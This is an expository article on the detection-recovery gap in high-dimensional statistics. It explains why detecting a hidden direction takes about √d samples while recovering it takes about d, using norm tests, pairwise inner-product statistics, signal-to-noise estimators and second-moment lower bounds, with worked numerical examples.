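# Detecting a hidden signal and recovering it: why the two need different amounts of data in high dimensions

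## Two questions about the same data: is there a signal, and what is it?

Detection means deciding whether noisy data contain a hidden signal, and recovery means estimating that signal. The two tasks take roughly the same amount of data when the data have only a few dimensions, but recovery can take far more in high-dimensional statistics, where the measured features are about as numerous as the samples, or more so. Suppose the signal is a direction in d-dimensional space. Detecting that some direction is present takes about √d samples, while estimating it takes about d. For d = 10,000, that is 100 samples for detection and 10,000 for recovery, up to constant factors. With a sample size between the two, a statistician can be confident that a signal exists but cannot recover it. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, call this a detection-recovery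 gap.

The gap can be useful. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, imagine a team that has records on 20,000 genes from a few hundred patients. That is far too little data to learn a predictor of disease. But √20,000 is about 141, so the team may already be able to estimate how good a predictor it could build with more patients, and whether some other kind of measurement would serve it better. (The √d figure assumes that the team knows how the genes correlate with one another. If it does not, the price goes up.)

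### The null model and the planted model

In a detection problem, we have to decide which of two models the data came from. The null model is the distribution of the data when there is no hidden signal. The planted model is the distribution when there is one, usually chosen at random.

The simplest example is the Gaussian mean. Under the null model, each of the n samples is pure noise, drawn independently from N(0, I) in d dimensions. Under the planted model, the samples are drawn independently from N(εw, I), where w is a single unit vector chosen uniformly at random. Every sample is then shifted by a distance ε in the same unknown direction. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1, a typical sample has length about 100, and the shift moves each coordinate by roughly 0.01, against noise of size 1. That is too small to see in a single sample, but the signal can be detected from many samples because they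 all share the same shift.

The other example is linear regression on a hidden direction. Each sample pairs an input x from N(0, I) with a label y = ⟨w, x⟩ + noise, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product, the length of x's projection on w. Under the null model, the labels follow the same bell curve but are independent of the inputs. The curves must match because otherwise one could detect the signal from the spread of the labels alone. Kong and Valiant rescale the labels to variance 1 and measure the signal by the fraction of that variance explained by the best linear function of x. This fraction is one half when w has length 1 and the noise has variance 1. Linear regression is a special case of the single-index model, in which y depends on x only through ⟨w, x⟩, but can do so through any function and with any kind of noise.

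### What counts as success

A test is a rule that takes the data and returns either "null" or "planted". It can make two kinds of error, a false alarm or a miss, and is usually judged by the sum of their probabilities. A rule that ignores the data and always returns "null" never raises a false alarm but always misses a signal, so its sum is 1, and a useful test must have a smaller sum. In *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, Wu and Xu (2018) call it strong detection when the sum tends to zero as the problem grows, and weak detection when the sum only stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

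Papers on sample sizes often require only that each error probability be at most 1/3. Reducing it to δ increases the number of samples needed by only a factor of order log(1/δ), because one can run the test on several fresh batches of data and take the majority result. *Test without Trust* (2018) restates this standard argument.

For these two models, it makes no difference whether a test must work for every direction w or only for a typical one. Rotating the Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so a statistician can randomly rotate the vectors before testing, which turns even the worst direction into a typical one.

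For recovery, the statistician returns a unit vector ŵ, whose quality is measured by the overlap ⟨ŵ, w⟩, the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w. An overlap of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the vectors are orthogonal. The squared distance between ŵ and w is 2 − 2⟨ŵ, w⟩, so a bound on the overlap gives a bound on the distance, and vice versa. Weak recovery means that the overlap stays above some fixed positive number as d grows, and strong recovery means that it gets arbitrarily close to 1. These terms vary between papers. Wu and Xu use "correlated recovery" for roughly what is called weak recovery here, while Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2019), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, use "weak recovery" for the much stricter requirement of finding the location of a sparse signal with a vanishing fraction of mistakes.

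The sample complexity of a task is the number of samples it needs, up to constant factors, as the dimension grows. So the 100 in the running example is only an order of magnitude, and a real test with small error may need several hundred.

### Two random directions are nearly perpendicular

If w and a blind guess at it are independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, their overlap has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. To see why, we can rotate the space until w lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the guess's first coordinate, which has mean zero by symmetry. The squares of the guess's d coordinates add up to 1 and, also by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

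Almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For d = 10,000, the overlap between a random unit vector and a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, and an overlap of that size corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees. An overlap beyond 0.05 in either direction is more than five standard deviations from zero and has a probability below one in a million.

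Weak recovery requires a fixed overlap with the signal w, not just an improvement on chance, because an estimate can beat chance and still be nearly perpendicular to w. In the Gaussian mean model with ε = 1, d = 10,000 and n = 100 samples, the average of the samples is w plus noise of length about 10, so its overlap with w is about 0.1. That is ten times better than a blind guess, but it corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. With n = √d, as in this example, the overlap shrinks like d^(−1/4) as d grows.

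Testing a random direction is also a poor way to detect the signal. Suppose we project all the samples onto one and check whether their average differs from zero. The signal in that projection is only about ε/√d, so averaging the noise down to that size takes about d/ε² samples, which is already enough for recovery.

### Four ways to measure how far apart two distributions are

To prove that a task is impossible with n samples, we must rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. The proofs do this by bounding how much two distributions P and Q, with densities p and q, can differ. The textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) covers the measures of difference below, each of which serves one purpose here.

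Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of [P(A) − Q(A)] = ½ ∫ |p − q|

The smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities, over all tests, is exactly 1 − TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance between the planted model P and the null model Q. The integral that defines this distance is hard to compute directly because P averages over every possible w.

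Chi-squared divergence is the substitute. The likelihood ratio p/q shows how much more probable the data are under the planted model than under the null, and the chi-squared divergence is its variance under the null:

χ²(P‖Q) = average under Q of (p/q − 1)² = ∫ (p − q)²/q

Since TV is at most ½√χ², no test works well when χ² is small. For example, if χ² is 0.01, then TV is at most 0.05 and the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 0.95. A large χ² does not show that detection is possible, because a few rare data sets with an enormous likelihood ratio can make χ² large even when detection is impossible.

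Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = average under P of log(p/q)

Österreicher traces the Kullback–Leibler divergence to cryptanalysis. It adds up over independent samples, so if one sample from N(εw, I) has divergence ε²/2 from the null, n samples have nε²/2. This holds only when w is fixed, because samples that share a random w are not independent. The lower bound for recovery uses the divergence to measure the difference between one candidate direction and another.

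Mutual information is a measure of how much the data reveal about w:

I(w; data) = average over w of KL(P_w‖P̄)

Here P_w is the distribution of the data when the direction is w, and P̄, the planted model, is the average of P_w over all w. The unit is the nat, which uses the natural logarithm where the bit uses base 2. The mutual information is zero if the distribution of the data doesn't depend on w. Fano's inequality uses an upper bound on the mutual information to limit how well any method can guess w. Mutual information is no easier to compute than total variation, but Joshi and colleagues bound it above by the average KL divergence between the data distributions for pairs of candidate directions, which is easy to compute.

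### The result, and where it comes from

| Model | Samples for detection, about | Samples for recovery, about |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, signal of length ε | √d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Regression, signal explains a fixed share of the label's variance | √d | d |
| Gaussian mean with d = 10,000 and ε = 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Statisticians derived the first row through minimax testing, which studies how strong a signal must be for a test to detect it wherever it lies. *Adaptive minimax testing in the discrete regression scheme* dates the start of this literature to a 1982 paper by Ingster, with Ermakov among those who followed around 1990. Most early results were asymptotic, but Baraud (2000), in *Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection*, gave bounds that hold at any fixed noise level. For a single noisy observation of a d-dimensional signal, with noise variance σ² in each coordinate,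 the smallest squared length that a test can detect is of order √d·σ², while the squared error of the best estimate is of order d·σ². Averaging n samples produces such an observation, with σ² = 1/n. Setting each quantity equal to ε² and solving for n gives the two entries in the first row.

Computer scientists found the same square-root scaling in property testing. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) describes Goldreich and Ron's work on the basic question of whether samples come from the uniform distribution or from one far from it. Without assumptions about a distribution over N outcomes, testing even the simplest properties requires at least order √N samples, while learning all N probabilities takes order N. In the same tradition, *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a test for the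 Gaussian mean that uses order √d/ε² samples, the optimal number.

For regression, Kong and Valiant show that order √d samples suffice for detection, building on earlier work by Dicker and by Verzelen and Gassiat. They also state that every test needs at least a constant times √d samples, even when the signal accounts for about 99 percent of the label's variance. More recent interest comes from the theory of learning single-index models, a simplified setting for studying how neural networks pick out features. Damian and colleagues, in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024), worked out how many samples fast algorithms need to learn these models. Joshi and colleagues extended the analysis beyond Gaussian inputs and pointed out that, when the label has a clear linear trend along w, detection takes about √d samples and recovery takes order d.

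### Why counting the answers is only a first guess

The natural explanation for the gap is that recovery means estimating about d numbers, while detection only needs a one-bit answer, yes or no. *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (2026) appeals to a similar intuition, that recovering a signal should require more information than detecting it.

Counting equations and unknowns explains reasonably well why recovery needs so much data. In regression without noise, each sample gives one linear equation in the d unknown coordinates of w. If d is 10,000, a hundred samples determine only the part of w that lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, which on average holds 1 percent of w's squared length. The rest of w could point in any direction in the remaining 9,900 dimensions. Kong and Valiant note that even without noise, achieving any constant correlation with the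 labels takes an amount of data linear in d.

Detection doesn't always need less data than recovery, even though it only asks for a yes-or-no answer. Baraud found that when only a few coordinates of the signal are nonzero, in unknown positions, the thresholds for testing whether a signal is present and for estimating it are of the same order. The paper on cumulant tensors describes a regime in which efficient detection is harder than efficient recovery, if a conjecture about the limits of fast algorithms holds.

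Counting bits also fails to explain the detection column, which is more puzzling. Suppose the statistician already knew w. Projecting each sample on w gives one number per sample, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a mean of ε if the signal is present and 0 if it is absent. With ε = 1, averaging sixteen of these numbers reduces the noise to 0.25, and a cut-off at one half then gives the wrong answer about 2 percent of the time in either case. Sixteen samples are therefore enough in any number of dimensions. Detection needs on the order of √d samples only because w is unknown, and counting bits doesn't explain why the number is √d rather than log d or d. Testing along a random direction would take on the order of d samples. A test that needs only √d has to combine evidence from all directions at once, without choosing one.

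## How a test finds a signal with about √d samples

A statistician can combine evidence from all directions, without choosing one, by averaging the samples and measuring the length of the average. If the samples are pure noise, this length is predictable. A shift shared by all the samples makes the average longer, and the expected increase doesn't depend on the shift's direction.

### The norm test

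Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, describe the test in a few lines. Add up the samples and divide by √n:

Z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/√n

The vector Z is √n times the sample mean, so the noise in each coordinate has variance 1 for any n. The test computes the squared length ‖Z‖² and returns "planted" if it exceeds d + nε²/2 and "null" otherwise.

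Under the null model, ‖Z‖² is a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, and the squares are independent, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. Under the planted model, the j-th coordinate of Z has mean √n·ε·w_j, which raises the average of its square by nε²w_j². The squares of w's coordinates add up to 1, so the total rises by nε²:

Null model: mean d, variance 2d

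Planted model: mean d + nε², variance 2d + 4nε²

The threshold lies halfway between the two means. For the test to work, the shift nε² has to be a few times larger than the standard deviation √(2d). The shift grows with n, while the null standard deviation stays where it is, so a sample size of

n = C√d/ε²

is enough, where C depends only on how much error the statistician tolerates. At this sample size the extra variance under the planted model, 4nε², is of order √d and hardly matters next to 2d. A signal longer than ε is easier still to detect.

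The square root comes from cancellation. The random fluctuations of the d squares are some positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows like √d rather than d. The signal's contributions are themselves squares, so they are all positive and add up without cancelling. Without the squaring, the positive and negative coordinates of w would mostly cancel too. Adding up the raw coordinates of Z is the same as projecting the data on one fixed direction, which takes about d samples to detect the signal.

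The classical test for a Gaussian mean, which Hotelling published in 1931, doesn't work with so few samples. It weights the sample mean by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, and that matrix has no inverse when there are fewer samples than dimensions. The norm test avoids the problem by assuming the noise covariance is known.

The test also relies on the noise being independent across coordinates. Canonne, Chen and colleagues point out in *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (2021) that the length of the sample mean stays close to its true value when coordinates are independent, but need not when they are correlated. As an extreme case, suppose each sample is either v or −v with equal probability, where v is a fixed vector with entries ±1. The true mean is zero, but ‖Z‖² is now d times the square of a single random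 number. It therefore fluctuates by about d, and the test cannot detect a shift of order √d. For data with ±1 entries, Canonne and colleagues construct a more elaborate test that allows arbitrary correlations in the planted model and still needs only about √d/ε² samples when ε is at most 1.

### The running example with 500 samples

With d = 10,000, ε = 1 and n = 500, ‖Z‖² averages 10,000 under the null model and 10,500 under the planted model, and the threshold is 10,250. The null standard deviation is √20,000, or about 141, so the threshold is 1.77 standard deviations above the null mean, and pure noise exceeds it about 4 percent of the time. Under the planted model, the standard deviation is about 148, and the test misses the signal about 5 percent of the time.

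The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, along with the overlap between the sample mean and w.

| Samples | Shift in ‖Z‖² | False alarms | Misses | Overlap of sample mean with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 200 | 24% | 24% | 0.14 |
| 500 | 500 | 4% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.30 |

At n = √d = 100, the test does better than guessing, but not by enough to be very useful. Its errors then fall quickly as n grows. Between 200 and 1,000 samples, the test's result goes from weak evidence to near certainty, while the overlap only doubles.

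Z consists of a signal of length √n·ε and nearly perpendicular noise of length about √d, so for n = 500 the overlap is about

√n·ε / √(d + nε²) = 22.4/102.5 ≈ 0.22

which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. Only about 5 percent of the squared length of Z lies along w. No other estimate has a larger expected overlap in this model. The likelihood of a candidate direction depends on the data only through its inner product with the sample mean, and all directions are equally probable beforehand, so the direction of the sample mean is the best guess.

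If n stays at 5√d, the overlap of 0.22 shrinks toward zero as d grows, so it doesn't count as weak recovery. The test still works because the shift is 5√d and the null standard deviation is 1.41√d, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 4 percent in any high dimension. For d = 100 million, the test needs 50,000 samples and works as well as before, but the sample mean has an overlap of only 0.022 with w.

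### Many weak agreements between pairs

Expanding the square shows where the evidence comes from:

‖Z‖² = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + (2/n) Σ_{i<j} ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

The first sum, the average squared length of the samples, provides almost no evidence of the signal. In the running example, the signal raises this sum by 1, while its standard deviation is about 6. Nearly all the evidence is in the second sum, which adds up the inner products of all pairs of different samples.

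The inner product of two samples of pure noise has mean zero and standard deviation √d = 100. If both samples contain the shift εw, the mean becomes ε² = 1, which is too small to detect from a single pair. But 500 samples form 124,750 pairs. Under the null model, the inner products are uncorrelated, even for pairs that share a sample, so their variances add. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 35,300, while its mean under the planted model is 124,750. That mean is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, the same ratio as 500 to 141 in the norm test.

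Counting pairs also explains why detection takes about √d samples, rather than log d or d. Over N pairs, the signal adds up to Nε² and the noise to √(Nd), so the signal matches the noise when N is about d/ε⁴. Since n samples form roughly n²/2 pairs, about √d/ε² samples are enough. Similarly, in the birthday problem, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday because they form 253 pairs.

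*Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives the same calculation. A single inner product has size about √d, up to logarithmic factors. The sum over all n² ordered pairs, including each sample with itself, is about nd + n²ε², with an error of order n√d when the signal is weak. No single sample determines the result. In the running example, when there is a signal, the 499 inner products that involve a given sample add up to about 499 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,200, while the halfway threshold for the sum over all pairs is about 62,000.

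The inner products between samples can show that the samples share a direction, and how strong the shift is, but they contain no information about which direction it is. Rotating all the samples together also rotates the hidden direction w but leaves every inner product unchanged, so the inner products have the same distribution for every w.

The statistician can compute the sum over pairs without going through them one at a time, because it equals half the difference between ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖² and ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖². In *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple*, Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the squared lengths another way. They divide the data into two equal batches and take the inner product of the batch averages. No sample is multiplied by itself, so the result has mean ε² under the planted model and mean zero under the null, with no need to subtract d.

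This version is easy to analyze, but it uses only pairs of samples with one member in each batch, about half of all pairs. With 500 samples in the running example, the inner product of the two 250-sample averages has standard deviation 0.4 under the null and mean 1 when the signal is present. A threshold of 0.5 gives error rates of about 11 percent, compared with 4 or 5 percent for the norm test. Both tests need on the order of √d/ε² samples.

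### The same test for regression

In regression, the inputs have mean zero whether or not there is a signal, so the length of their average is no help. The signal shows up only in the relation between inputs and labels. To bring it out, multiply each input by its label. Write the coefficient vector as εw, with the labels scaled to variance 1, so that ε² is the share of the label's variance that the signal explains. The vector y·x then has mean εw under the planted model and mean zero under the null. Each labeled sample has become a noisy observation of εw, and the inner product of two such observations is

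yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2018), in *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, base a test on these products. Their statistic adds them up over all N = n(n−1)/2 pairs and divides by the standard deviation of the sum under the null model:

t = (1/√(Nd)) Σ_{i<j} yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

Without a signal, t behaves like a standard normal variable in large samples, so the statistician can read the threshold for any desired false alarm rate from a normal table. The probability of a miss tends to zero when nε²/√d tends to infinity, provided that d is small compared with n². The inputs needn't be Gaussian. Independent coordinates with bounded fourth moments are enough. (Ingster and colleagues combine this test with one that uses only the variance of the labels, which is no help when the null model has the same label variance.)

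Ingster and colleagues also connect t with the norm test. The vector (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is a crude estimate of the d regression coefficients, and t is the squared length of this vector, up to centering and scaling. So the test adds up the squares of d coefficient estimates, each far too noisy to use alone.

In each pairwise product, the inner product ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ measures how alike two inputs are, and yᵢyⱼ is positive when the two labels fall on the same side of their average. If the labels depend linearly on the inputs, in any direction, then similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Geneticists use this fact to estimate how much of a trait is inherited without having to know which genes are responsible, since people with more similar genomes should be more similar in the trait. Kong and Valiant note that their regression estimator is essentially the same, after rescaling, as a method Haseman and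 Elston introduced in genetics in 1972.

Kong and Valiant offer another intuition, which connects the problem to the Gaussian mean. They divide the inputs into those with positive labels and those with negative labels. If the labels are pure noise, both groups have the same mean. If the labels have no noise, the two means are 2√(2/π), or about 1.6, apart in the direction of w. With few samples, the average of each group is a poor estimate of its mean, but the errors largely cancel when the squared differences across the d coordinates are added to estimate the squared distance between the means.

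Suppose d = 10,000 and the signal explains half of the label's variance, so ε² = 0.5. Each pair of samples then contributes a signal of 0.5 against noise of 100. This is half the signal per pair that the Gaussian mean gave, so the test needs twice as many samples, and 1,000 give the error rates of about 4 and 5 percent that 500 gave there. The crude coefficient vector again has an overlap of only about 0.22 with w. Even noiseless labels would raise the limit to only about 0.32.

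### Measuring how strong the signal is

The average of yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ over all pairs also estimates the signal's strength. Its expected value is ε², so it estimates the share of the label's variance that a linear model could explain, even when there are too few samples to fit that model. The usual estimate of the noise level fails here because it relies on the errors left by a least-squares fit. With fewer samples than dimensions, least squares fits the labels perfectly and leaves no errors.

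Dicker (2012), in *Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models*, found a way around this that amounts to solving two equations in two unknowns. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, y the vector of labels, τ² the variance due to the signal and σ² the variance of the noise. For independent standard Gaussian inputs,

average of ‖y‖²/n = τ² + σ²

average of ‖Xᵀy‖²/n² = ((d + n + 1)/n)·τ² + (d/n)·σ²

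We can compute both left-hand sides from the data. The two equations weight τ² and σ² differently, so solving them gives unbiased estimates of both. This works even when d is larger than n, and it doesn't require w to be sparse.

Verzelen and Gassiat (2016), in *Adaptive estimation of High-Dimensional Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, reached a similar estimator from the geometry of the labels. In the n-dimensional space of label vectors, the noise has no preferred direction, while the signal lines up slightly more with the leading eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between inputs, than with the others. Measuring this slight alignment separates signal from noise. They proved that the estimated share has a mean squared error of at most a constant times d/n² when d is at least n, and that no method improves on this order when w has many nonzero coordinates. The estimate therefore becomes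 accurate once n is much larger than √d, at sample sizes still too small to recover w.

Kong and Valiant extended the result beyond Gaussian data. Their algorithm forms XXᵀ and keeps only the entries above the diagonal, so that each pair counts once and no sample is paired with itself. It then subtracts the average of the pairwise products from the average squared label, which leaves the unexplained variance. When the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, this estimate has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most a constant times

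C√(d + n)/(δn)

where C bounds the fourth moments of the data and equals 3 in the Gaussian linear model.

The proof works out the variance of the sum by adding the covariances between the terms, each of which comes from one pair of samples. Two pairs with no sample in common are independent, so their covariance is zero. About n³ combinations of two pairs share one sample, and each contributes at most a constant. Each of the roughly n²/2 pairs also contributes its own variance, which is about d. The total is of order n²(d + n). Dividing by the square of the number of pairs gives a variance of order (d + n)/n² for the average, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives the error bound.

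As long as n is well below d, the error is about √d/n, so doubling the sample halves it. Most statistical errors shrink only by a factor of √2 when the sample doubles. The error shrinks faster here because, again, doubling the sample quadruples the number of pairs. Once n exceeds d, the error shrinks at the usual rate.

Dicker gives explicit variances, which show how much the constants in these rates matter in practice. For d = 10,000 and a signal that explains half the variance, the estimate of the explained share has a standard deviation of about 0.29 with 500 samples, 0.15 with 1,000 and 0.08 with 2,000. For the medical team with records on 20,000 genes, 400 patients would give a standard deviation of about 0.5, even if the team knew exactly how the genes correlate. The team could hardly use that estimate to tell a useless set of measurements from an excellent one. Reducing the standard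 deviation to 0.1 would take about 2,000 patients, which is still only a tenth of the number of genes. "A few hundred patients" is therefore optimistic for this use, though the argument for collecting a small sample first still holds.

Kong and Valiant also suggest that a company selling data could give a prospective buyer a sample large enough to estimate how well the full data set would predict what the buyer cares about, but too small to build the predictor.

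Whatever the relation between x and y, the method estimates the share of the variance in y that the best linear function of x explains, so the labels don't have to come from a linear model with independent noise. It doesn't detect any other kind of dependence. For example, if x is Gaussian and y depends on x only through the square of ⟨w, x⟩, then y·x has mean zero and the estimated share is close to zero, however strong the relation is.

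A variant of this test handles yes-or-no labels. Kong and Valiant assume Gaussian inputs and labels of +1 or −1, where the probability of +1 is a known increasing function of the signal and the two labels are equally common overall. The average pairwise product then determines the length of the hidden coefficient vector, which in turn determines the error rate of the best linear classifier. For inputs with identity covariance, the estimated error rate is off by at most a constant times (√d/n)^(1/2), so order √d samples suffice here too.

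### Experiments on synthetic and real data

Kong and Valiant first tested the regression estimator on data that match the theory. They drew Gaussian inputs in 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 dimensions, chose a random direction for the signal, set the noise to one third of the label's variance, and ran 50 trials at each sample size. The estimator recovered the noise share accurately with fewer samples than dimensions, where even the best linear predictor that could be learned from the data did poorly. The classical least-squares estimate works only when n exceeds d, and it varied widely from trial to trial unless n was much larger than d.

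The results looked better in higher dimensions, as the theory predicts. If the number of samples is a tenth of the dimension, Dicker's formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.46 for d = 1,000, 0.15 for d = 10,000 and 0.07 for d = 50,000. When the number of samples is a fixed fraction of d, the estimate improves as d grows, but recovery stays equally hard.

Kong and Valiant's first real data set contained 150,000 wine reviews, each with a tasting note of about 40 words and a score between 80 and 100 points. They wanted to estimate how well a linear model could predict the score from the note. They turned the notes into numbers in two ways, both using standard word vectors, which represent each word as a list of 100 numbers. The first version joined the vectors of the first 20 words and had 1,950 dimensions after they dropped the directions with the least variance. The second used products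 of the vectors for pairs of words and had 9,000 dimensions. With the full data, linear models explained about 30 percent of the variance in the scores using the first version and 53 percent using the second. These figures were the benchmark for the estimates from small samples.

The inputs' covariance was far from the identity, so Kong and Valiant used the large collection of notes, without the scores, to even out the variances, and then applied a version of their method for unknown covariance. They describe the results as promising and consistent with the synthetic experiments. The least-squares estimate was clearly biased when n was close to d, probably because some wines had similar notes and similar scores, so the noise was not independent. The pairwise estimator didn't seem to be affected. One advantage the method had in the wine test was plenty of unlabeled data for estimating the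 covariance, which is realistic for text but less so for patients.

For classification, they estimated how well a linear classifier could separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. For each of various sample sizes, they drew 50 random subsets from 58,808 images. With fewer than 400 images, the method already gave a reasonable estimate of the best achievable error rate, although the data clearly violate the assumptions of the theorem. Ordinary logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, separated the training images perfectly even with 1,500 of them but did poorly on new images, so its training error did not show how well a linear classifier could do.

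This result is good evidence that the method works on real data with fewer samples than dimensions. It is weaker evidence for the √d rate, because 400 images is about half the dimension of 784 and far more than √784 = 28. The support for the rate comes from the proofs and from the synthetic data, where Kong and Valiant could vary the dimension and knew the right answer.

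## Why no test can do with fewer than about √d samples

Statisticians use the second-moment method to show that no test can do with fewer than about √d samples, the number the norm test needs. The method measures how much the likelihood ratio varies when the data are pure noise. If the ratio is nearly always close to 1, the data are about as probable under the planted model as under the null, and no test can do much better than guessing.

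### Averaging over two independent directions

Let L be the likelihood ratio of the planted model to the null, and let L_w be the ratio for one fixed direction w. The planted model draws w at random, so L is the average of L_w over all directions. Let C be the second moment of L under the null, which is the average of L². Since L has mean 1 under the null, its variance is C − 1. This variance is the chi-squared divergence.

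Squaring an average over one random direction gives the same result as averaging over two independent ones, u and v:

C = average over u and v of [average under the null of L_u·L_v]

Wu and Xu credit this step to Ingster and Suslina. The step makes the calculation manageable because L is an integral over the whole sphere, while L_u·L_v involves only two fixed directions.

To see how C limits a test, let E be the set of data for which the test returns "planted". The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

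P(E) ≤ √(C·Q(E))

where P is the planted model and Q the null. Here P(E) is the probability of catching a signal and Q(E) is the false alarm rate. If C stays bounded as d grows, any test whose false alarm rate tends to zero must miss nearly every signal, so strong detection is impossible. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019), in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*, present this classical argument before adapting it to fast algorithms by keeping only the low-degree polynomial part of L. Weak detection is impossible too if C tends to 1, because the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 1 − ½√(C − 1).

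### The bound for the Gaussian mean

Let S be the sum of the n samples. For a fixed direction, the likelihood ratio is

L_w = exp(ε⟨w, S⟩ − nε²/2)

so the product for two directions is

L_u·L_v = exp(ε⟨u + v, S⟩ − nε²)

Under the null, ⟨u + v, S⟩ is normal with mean zero and variance n‖u + v‖², which equals 2n(1 + ⟨u, v⟩) because u and v have length 1. The exponential of a normal variable with mean zero and variance s² averages exp(s²/2). Applying this to the product leaves exp(nε²⟨u, v⟩), so

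C = average over u and v of exp(nε²⟨u, v⟩)

*Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore, Vershynin and colleagues, 2016) uses a general version of this formula. For any random signal in additive Gaussian noise of variance 1, the exponent is the inner product of two independent draws of the signal. Here the draws are two tables of n identical rows, with every row equal to εu in one and εv in the other, which gives the factor nε².

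The overlap ⟨u, v⟩ behaves much like a normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/d. If it were exactly normal, the average would be exp(n²ε⁴/(2d)). On the sphere, the odd moments are also zero and the even moments are no larger than those of the normal variable, so expanding the exponential term by term gives

C ≤ exp(n²ε⁴/(2d))

The bound is close to 1 when n is much smaller than √d/ε², and stays bounded when n is a fixed multiple of that. Two random directions have an overlap of about 1/√d, so the exponent nε²⟨u, v⟩ reaches a size of about 1 only when n is about √d/ε².

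With d = 10,000, ε = 1 and n = 50, the exponent n²ε⁴/(2d) is 0.125 and C is at most 1.13. The two error probabilities of any test then add up to at least 1 − ½√0.133, or about 0.82, compared with 1 for guessing. A test with a 1 percent false alarm rate detects the signal at most 11 percent of the time.

The table compares the bound with the errors of the norm test. When C is above 2, the last two rows use the fact that the errors add up to at least 1/C, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality above.

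| Samples | Second moment, at most | Sum of errors, any test, at least | Sum of errors, norm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 268,000 | 0.000004 | 0.09 |

The bound is nearly tight at 50 samples and useless at 500, but it still gives the right scaling. For both error probabilities to be at most 1/3, C must be at least 1.44, which requires at least 0.86√d/ε² samples, or 86 in the running example. The norm test needs about 125.

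The norm test is the best possible test here. The likelihood ratio, averaged over all directions, depends on the data only through the length of S and increases with that length. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Kunisky and colleagues also review, no test has a lower miss probability than a likelihood ratio test with the same false alarm rate. So the last column shows almost exactly how well the best test can do. The second-moment method is more useful in models where the likelihood ratio doesn't reduce to a single number, such as regression.

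### The bound for regression

Let ρ be the correlation between the label y and the projection ⟨w, x⟩, with the labels scaled to variance 1. Then ρ² is the share of the label's variance that the signal explains, which we wrote as ε² for the regression test. In the null model, the labels have the same distribution but are independent of the inputs.

For one sample, we can expand the likelihood ratio in Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and whose members are uncorrelated when z is standard normal:

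L_w = 1 + ρ·h₁(⟨w, x⟩)h₁(y) + ρ²·h₂(⟨w, x⟩)h₂(y) + …

When we multiply L_u by L_v and average under the null, the terms of different order cancel. For terms of the same order k, the average of hₖ(y)² is 1 and the average of hₖ(⟨u, x⟩)hₖ(⟨v, x⟩) is ⟨u, v⟩ᵏ. What remains is a geometric series:

1 + ρ²⟨u, v⟩ + ρ⁴⟨u, v⟩² + … = 1/(1 − ρ²⟨u, v⟩)

This is a special case of a formula in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that covers any dependence on one hidden direction.

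The samples are independent once u and v are fixed, so n samples give the factor (1 − ρ²⟨u, v⟩)^(−n). The overlap ⟨u, v⟩ is typically tiny in high dimensions, which makes this factor close to exp(nρ²⟨u, v⟩), the Gaussian-mean formula with ρ in place of ε. When n is much smaller than d, C is therefore about exp(n²ρ⁴/(2d)), and detection needs on the order of √d/ρ² samples. If the signal explains half the variance and d = 10,000, the error probabilities of any test on 100 samples add up to at least about 0.82, the same as for 50 samples in the Gaussian mean example.

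Removing the label noise doesn't change the √d scaling. With ρ = 1, the factor becomes infinite when u = v, but u and v are so rarely near each other on a high-dimensional sphere that the average stays finite and close to exp(n²/(2d)) for n much smaller than d.

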